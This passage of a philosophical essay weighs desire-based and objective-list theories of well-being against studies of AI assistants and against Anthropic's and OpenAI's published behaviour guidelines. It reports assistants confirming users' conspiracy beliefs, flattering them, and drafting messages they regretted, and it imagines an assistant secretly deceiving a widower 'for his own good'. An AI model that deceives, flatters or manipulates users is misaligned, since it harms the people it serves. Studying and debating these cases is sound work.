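Trials with assigned topics can't show what people ask for when they use an assistant on their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: the assistant might lead someone to false beliefs, someone might adopt its value judgements in place of their own, or someone might let it make decisions that don't fit their values.

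Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, at 0.076 per cent. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk. Anthropic, which employed two of the researchers, says that its assistant's influence in personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The low rates are consistent with this claim, but a conversation can be free of these risks and still not help the user.

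To find out what users thought, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. But the share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values because of the assistant.

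In one group of about fifty cases, users had sent messages that the assistant wrote or helped to write to partners, relatives or people they were dating. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These users got the messages they asked for, and may well have liked them when they read them, but the messages often led to rejection or a worse quarrel. An actual-desire theory can count this as a loss without correcting anyone's desires, because the users themselves wanted the relationships to go well.

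Most of the people who came to believe something false expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted people over conspiracies that the assistant had confirmed. If a woman leaves her partner because she wrongly believes he is having her followed, she gets what she wants when he is gone. An informed-desire theory implies that this does her no good if she would have wanted to stay had she known the truth. A summative theory can reach a similar verdict by counting what she has lost. She presumably wants not to be deceived, so her losses include one she hasn't discovered, of the kind Parfit describes. Her thumbs-up for the assistant doesn't show whether she is better off according to either theory.

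The contrast between the two kinds of rating is partly a result of the method. The researchers often recognised that people had acted against their values because those people said they regretted it, so their low ratings are unsurprising. The researchers also did not follow up with users, so a man who regretted a message a month later and never told Claude would look like a satisfied user.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage these risky answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to elicit them, produced up to 32 answers to each, and used a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training to select the best. Selecting answers this way did little to change how likely they were to be risky. Training on preferences therefore doesn't have to push an assistant towards such answers, though this reward model did little to discourage them.

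### Help with people's own aims

Most of these studies looked for harm in conversations about personal troubles. People also use assistants for many other things, where it is often easier to tell whether they got what they wanted. Software development made up about 40 per cent of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and fewer than 1 per cent of those showed even a moderate risk. A programmer who asks for help with a bug can run the program to see whether it is fixed. If she wanted it fixed so that she could release a game she has been making for years, the fix also helps her get something she wants for its own sake.

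Writing at work is a less certain case. In a 2023 experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave some professionals access to ChatGPT for short writing tasks typical of their jobs. They finished faster than those without access, and graders rated their work higher. But the researchers set the tasks, so the result shows that an assistant can help people do what someone else asks of them. The benefit to an employee depends partly on whether the time saved lets her do something she wants, such as leaving early to see her children, or is filled with more reports to write.

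An AI assistant can give a student the answers he asks for but undermine the learning he wanted them for. In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students one of two assistants while they practised mathematics. One simply answered their questions, and the other gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare. Both groups solved more practice problems than students who had no assistant. When all the students then took an exam without help, those who had been given answers did worse than those who had never had an assistant, while those who had been given hints did about as well.

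A student who wanted to learn mathematics was probably worse off with the assistant that gave him answers, even though it did what he asked. If he only wanted to finish his exercises and go outside, he got what he wanted, and an actual-desire theorist has to count that in the assistant's favour. The lower exam mark may still frustrate other desires later, such as a wish to study engineering.

A better-designed tutor may avoid this harm and even improve learning. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that Harvard physics students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material. The researchers had built the tutor around methods known to help students learn, so the result may not apply to students who use an ordinary assistant on their own.

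The most direct evidence that chatbots can help people achieve their own aims comes from mental health. In another 2025 study, Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave some participants Therabot, a chatbot trained for therapy, and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among those given Therabot. People who sign up for such a trial presumably want to feel better, so on almost any version of the desire theory, the improvement benefits them.

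We should be careful about generalizing from that result. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make a treatment look better than it would beside another activity. The researchers also monitored the conversations, which nobody does for most people who confide in a general assistant. Ordinary advice seems to do less. A 2025 paper by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues states its result in its title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Their participants may still have benefited by the standard of a desire theory if the advice helped them do something they wanted to do, which a survey of well-being may not detect.

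### How soon a verdict is possible

Under an actual-desire theory that counts every desire, it can be quick to judge that an assistant benefits someone who wants a bug fixed or a letter written. Flattery can also count as doing people a little good on the day. Judging personal advice requires knowing what happened next. In the invented example of the quarrel, the candid answer became better for the person than the flattering one after two weeks, but a real quarrel might take a year to mend or might end in a day. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their intentions in the same session, which was too soon to find out what happened next.

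An informed-desire theorist needs a different kind of evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic assistants as objective, fair or honest. Someone who values praise because he thinks it is impartial may stop wanting it when he learns that the assistant would have praised almost anything. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether people choose differently if they know how an assistant is set up to respond. For this theory, an afternoon of such testing might be more informative than another month of conversations with people who don't know how the assistant is set up.

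If only genuine attraction counts, people's pleasure in a warm or flattering answer is a benefit, and their ratings are fairly direct evidence of it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that ratings from a first conversation exaggerate this benefit, because much of the extra appeal faded within twenty conversations. The trial's four weeks were too short to show whether the appeal eventually disappears. On this theory, the attractions that people give up, such as the pleasure of a sister's company, also count.

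None of these studies lasted long enough to judge AI assistants by a global theory. A month of short conversations is a small part of a life, and few people have a preference about it as a whole. They may well have one about spending ten years consulting an assistant before every difficult conversation. Researchers would have to ask people who have lived that way for years whether they prefer it to the life they would otherwise have had, and by then the assistant may have influenced the preference they report.

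## Should AI be judged by satisfied desires or by other goods?

If an assistant can influence the preferences people use to judge it, developers may need a standard that doesn't depend on those preferences. Several groups of researchers have proposed standards such as people's health, friendships or abilities.

Suppose a widower plays chess online for six hours a day. He has no close friends, says he doesn't want any, and asks an AI assistant to find him stronger opponents. An assistant that aims to give him what he wants will look for opponents, while one that aims at other goods might also mention a nearby chess club.

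### The case against preferences

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) lists several faults in preferences. A preference may be too vague to act on, rest on false beliefs, harm other people, or have adapted to poor circumstances. The paper concludes that developers can't rely on revealed preferences, because people can click on a link without benefiting from it.

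Most of these objections apply to a measure of well-being, not to the desire theory itself. A desire theorist can agree that the widower's six hours a day are weak evidence that he wants to live like this. Harm to others is a reason to refuse some requests, but it doesn't show that the person who makes them would gain nothing. Only the objections about false beliefs and adaptation apply directly to the theory, and desire theorists disagree about how to answer them.

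Gabriel and colleagues also object to the theory itself, arguing that people often benefit from things they didn't know about or appreciate beforehand. The widower might wander into the club and love it. But an actual-desire theory can count the desires he would have once he was there, as with the monk and the garden. The objection works better against an assistant that only carries out requests, since he would never have asked for the club.

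In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise four assumptions that they find throughout research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each one is.
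- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

None of these is a theory of well-being. A desire theorist can hold that the widower benefits from getting what he wants and still deny that he acts rationally or that every system should give it to him.

Many systems that learn preferences run into practical trouble because they assume that people usually choose what they want and otherwise make random errors. Suppose the widower starts another game instead of phoning his daughter on 88 evenings out of 100. With the formula that reward models use, the system infers that he values the game ln(88/12), or about 2 units, more than the call. If he plays mostly from habit, his errors aren't random, and the system mistakes the habit for a strong preference.

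One of their arguments does apply to some desire theories. A utility function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one ranks higher or they tie. But someone choosing between law and music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after the law firm slightly raises its offer. If the two careers had tied, the higher salary would have made the person prefer law. A summative theory measures all desires on one scale, which may not be possible for this person's desires. The theorist can accept that neither life is better, but then exact totals of well-being are more precise than the facts allow.

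Critics also disagree about how far developers now rely on preferences. Developers train models on people's comparisons of answers, a method that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces to the economic theory of revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it themselves, so the model learns those standards. Their description seems better, since the raters are often not the users. Such training already aims at more than satisfying the user's desires, although raters can still mistake flattery for help.

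### When AI shapes the evidence

Papers published in 2026 add that AI changes what people want, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Ruan's argument is roughly this:

1. People's choices are good evidence of what benefits them only if the system that serves them did not shape their preferences.
2. AI systems can shape the preferences of the people they serve.
3. People's choices in response to these systems may therefore be poor evidence of what benefits them.

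The opening premise is too strong. A piano teacher shapes her pupils' tastes, but a pupil who still plays every evening ten years later probably benefits from it. It would be enough to say that choices are weaker evidence of benefit when a system has learned to produce them.

Even then, the conclusion is about evidence. It would count against the desire theory only if satisfying a desire that an AI system had induced did people little or no good. Ruan comes close to claiming this by contrasting induced preferences with well-informed commitments that people endorse on reflection and can still revise. Heathwood would reply, as he did about the Flowbee, that the origin of a desire doesn't matter in itself.

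Kanwal and Tran argue that we can't tell whether a system respects people's agency or has shaped what they want just by checking whether their expressed preferences are satisfied. This is clearly true if we check at a single moment. A record of a person's whole life would reveal more, because it would include the earlier desires that the system frustrated by changing what the person wanted.

Kanwal and Tran propose a system designed to improve a person's "true experienced well-being", which it can only estimate. This includes both satisfied preferences and objective parts of flourishing, so the proposal does not choose between theories of well-being. One constraint rules out outcomes that the person would reject in hindsight, given the preferences they end up with. By itself, this constraint would permit Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, so Kanwal and Tran also need limits on manipulation.

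An argument in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) bears on desire-satisfaction theories. Economists sometimes correct preferences by leaving out choices that people make while addicted, or by asking what they would choose with full information. But the preferences themselves don't settle which conditions to exclude or how much information counts as full. The paper concludes that these corrections rely on judgements about flourishing and authenticity that don't come from the preferences.

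This problem is serious for informed-desire theories. It is less serious for a theory like Heathwood's, which leaves desires uncorrected and counts only genuine attraction, because whether something appeals to a person is a psychological fact. Developers would still need assumptions about how minds work to infer that fact from behaviour, but they would not need to assume anything about what makes a life good.

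### Flourishing on the user's own terms

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want to train AI systems to help people flourish as well as to avoid harm. Their group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare current safety work to psychology when it studied mainly illness. In their view, safety training keeps an assistant away from dangerous behaviour, such as manipulation, but still allows a wide range of behaviour that is neither harmful nor much use to anyone's life.

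Laukkonen and colleagues understand flourishing broadly, to include health, meaning, character and close relationships, and they expect it to vary between people and cultures. Users and communities would decide what the system should pursue. A user might authorise it to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher-order goals, which the paper calls consented guidance. It contrasts this with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. The widower could ask the assistant to nag him about leaving the house, or to limit itself to chess.

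Consented guidance looks much like a theory that gives priority to second-order or global desires. Suppose the widower tells the assistant to stick to chess and never regrets it. If he is flourishing because he chose this life, the proposal is a desire theory. If he is missing something, flourishing does not depend on his choice, and his consent only limits what the assistant may do about it. Laukkonen and colleagues reject satisfying preferences without considering whether they are appropriate, which suggests the second reading, but they deliberately keep their definition open.

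They also suggest that a positive aim might prevent problems such as sycophancy before developers have to correct them one at a time. They support this partly by analogy with findings that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test, but we can infer little about how a language model will respond to training from evidence about people in therapy.

### What people are able to do

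The *capability approach*, developed by Sen and Nussbaum, judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. In Sen's standard example, a fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could have eaten. Similarly, two people may let an AI assistant write all their letters. If one could still write a good letter and the other no longer can, they differ in capability even though both get the letters they want.

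Ruan builds a theory of economic value on this idea. In this theory, an AI system has value to the extent that it gives people and communities more lasting capabilities to flourish than they would have had without it. People must also have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, and remain able to change their aims. By this standard, the widower's evenings matter less than whether he could stop playing and whether there is a club he could get to.

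A desire theorist can explain much of the appeal of capabilities. Desires change, so an option that someone doesn't want today may satisfy a desire next year. Most people also want to be able to leave a service, even while they enjoy it. The theories differ only over abilities that a person never wants to use and doesn't care about having. If the second letter-writer never minds having lost the skill, and never needs it, it is hard to say how the loss has made her worse off.

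*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes applying such a standard by measuring changes in physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, comparing them with what would have happened otherwise, and relating the difference to the resources used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant raises a workforce's financial score by 6 points and lowers its relational score by 4. The total rises by 2, but the paper's rules are meant to stop a gain in one area from hiding a serious loss in another. A summative desire theory has no such rule, so enough small satisfactions could outweigh the loss of a friendship.

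Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the framework in a field trial, that its weights have no empirical basis so far, and that it is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function. Someone would still have to decide how large a loss must be to count as serious.

### Recording why people value things

Edelman and colleagues think the main problem is how AI systems represent what people care about. A ranking of preferences records that someone puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she does so from ambition or social pressure. Developers also write down values in ordinary language, as in a list of principles for an assistant, but they depend on the model to interpret the words.

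One proposal is to use *thick models of value*, which would give values enough structure for an AI system to separate them from other influences on choice. A thick model might record that someone values health in order to be there for her children, or honesty because it makes trust possible. If she then asked for health advice, the system could work out that she wanted energy and enjoyment, not the longest possible life. The model would limit what can count as a value without specifying which values anyone should have.

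In a 2024 experiment, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an assistant should answer divisive questions, such as a request for advice about an abortion. The chatbot summarised each person's value as a set of things to pay attention to when choosing how to answer. Participants then judged, for pairs of values, whether someone who moved from one to the other in that situation had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people thought wiser in which situations. About 89 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, but this doesn't show that anyone would get better advice.

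A desire theorist could use these methods to find out what people want and why. But Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, and from addictions and passing fads. On an actual-desire theory, satisfying a taste is also good for a person. An assistant that took account of a woman's commitment to honesty but not her love of salty crisps would miss some of what makes her evenings pleasant. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

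### Scoring a model for flourishing

Developers can also test how well a model's answers support flourishing, for example with the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025). Its 1,229 questions cover seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith and spirituality. Some questions have a correct answer. Others are open requests like those a user might make, and other language models score the replies against written criteria for each area.

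The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a model scored 80 in six areas and 30 in faith, its ordinary average would be about 73, but its geometric mean would be about 70. Of the 28 models in the first round of testing, the best scored 72 out of 100, and faith was among the weakest areas.

The scores can show which models give answers the judges consider supportive, and in which areas a model does badly, but they don't measure how any user's life goes. If the widower asked how to spend his Sunday, an answer that urged him to phone his daughter might score well on relationships whether or not he phoned, and even if she had good reason not to speak to him. The judges are language models themselves, so they may share the blind spots of the models they score. A person with no interest in religion also has little reason to prefer an assistant that does better on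 faith.

To find out whether an assistant helps people flourish, researchers would have to give it to some people and not others, follow both groups, and decide what to measure. Gabriel and colleagues cite a study of people near the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation in reported well-being. A list theorist may reply that health is good in itself, however people say they feel. But the finding shows that one item on a list can be a poor guide to the others, so list theories also face measurement problems.

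### Who decides what is on the list?

These lists vary. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's widely used account of flourishing includes financial security but has no separate item for faith, while Ruan and colleagues add the condition of the planet. Philosophers disagree about whether to include religion, play and virtue. A desire theorist avoids these disputes by letting each person's desires determine what is good for them.

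People also seem to want different things from AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of answers, but most values appeared in fewer than a quarter. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to express unpopular views. Some people wanted a model to seem human, and others objected to this.

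These answers averaged only about 40 words, so a value that someone left out may still matter to them. The answers are also about how a tool should behave, and two people who want very different assistants may both want friends and good health. A list theorist can agree that people need different kinds of help to get the same goods.

*The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin, 2025) defends a principle for deciding what belongs on a list of goods. Most people must want the thing, and most who have it must welcome it, even if they didn't want it before. The satisfaction must last, which rules out revenge. People must be able to come to appreciate a benefit they had overlooked, and they must miss it badly when they lose it, as people do with health.

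These conditions all concern people's attitudes, and a desire theorist will say that those attitudes are what make the things good. Reichlin replies that widespread desire is only evidence that something is good. A shy person who never wanted friends may let others persuade him to try friendship, then find that it improves his life. Reichlin takes this to show that friendship's value did not depend on an earlier desire. But the example fits an actual-desire theory equally well, because by then he wants his friends.

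The two views differ about someone who tries something most people value and remains indifferent to it. Suppose the widower goes to the club every week for a year, makes friends there, and would not care if he never saw them again. On Reichlin's account, friendship can still be good for him, since most people want and value it. On a desire theory, the friendships in themselves have done him no good. What most people want is good evidence about a stranger, but it seems much weaker evidence about a man who has tried the club for a year. Both theories still give the assistant a reason to mention the club before he has tried it.

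### Does a list license interference?

Desire theorists often object that objective-list theories encourage paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. If friendship is good for the widower whether he wants it or not, an assistant might secretly match him with dull opponents until he gets bored and goes out.

A list theorist can reply that what is good for someone is a separate question from what others may do to him. The desire theorist uses the same distinction to explain why we needn't help a sadist who would benefit from hurting people. The list can also include autonomy, as Reichlin's does, so that the deception is bad for the widower in one way even if it works. But if autonomy is only one item among several, enough friendship could outweigh its loss. Someone who thinks the deception would be wrong however many friends he made needs to appeal to a right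 not to be deceived.

Desire theories can recommend the same trick. If the widower would love the club once he got there, his well-being may be higher on a summative theory if he is deceived than if he is left alone. The danger comes from letting a system maximize a person's good without other limits, and it arises on any theory that allows the system to know better than the person what is good for them.

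One difference favours the desire theory, which implies that the trick benefits him only if he comes to want something it brings him. On a list theory, he could hate every evening at the club and still be better off in one respect because he had friends. An assistant that relied on a list theory and wrongly thought it was helping him could therefore more easily explain away his complaints.

Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a good assistant helps people make informed choices without pretending to know which option is better when the choice is hard. They think it should also avoid manipulating people's values and may refuse to harm others. In the widower's case, the assistant might find the opponents, mention the club once, and not bring it up again unless he did.

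### What developers say they aim at

Developers' documents combine several of these standards. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants the assistant to think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to consider what users want from the current exchange and the goals behind their requests. For example, a programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. This fits an actual-desire theory because Claude considers what the person wants the request to achieve.

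Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to give weight to their long-term flourishing. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who wants working code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. This test resembles an informed-desire theory, and it likewise leaves open how much the person must know when they reflect. A student who only wants to finish his exercises might endorse getting the answers from Claude, then change his mind when he thinks about the exam.

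Other passages are closer to an objective-list theory. Anthropic says that Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be good for someone. It treats flattery and fostering isolation as harmful and paternalism as disrespectful, and it says that a caring presence encourages honesty, human connection and personal growth. The constitution does not settle whether connection is good for someone who doesn't want it.

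OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives more prominence to users' choices. OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and wants to maximize their autonomy within safety limits. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly say so, then respect the user's decision. Because the goals are the user's own, this resembles a global desire theory, with autonomy as a limit on what the assistant may do. In October 2025, OpenAI added a passage asking the assistant to support people's connections to the wider world, even if they see the assistant as a companion. Like Anthropic's remarks on isolation, this resembles an item on an objective list, although most users probably want such connections anyway.

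In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a statement published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it wants to help people "thrive in all the ways you want", which combines the language of flourishing with a desire theory. It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. This standard counts only the desires that people bring to the conversation. OpenAI added that it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. This measure relies on revealed preference, but people also come back to things out of habit.

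The statement also covers advice on personal decisions. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT should help them think the question through rather than answer it for them. A person who wanted a straight answer would not get one. An informed-desire theorist could defend this if thinking the question through would change what the person wanted, and a list theorist could defend it as protecting autonomy.

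OpenAI also proposed judging its own work by whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This resembles Stephen Darwall's account of welfare, except that Darwall asks what a caring person *ought* to want, while OpenAI asks how its staff would feel. People can be wrong about what is good for someone they love. The widower's daughter, for example, might feel reassured only if the assistant got him to go to the club, however much he disliked it.
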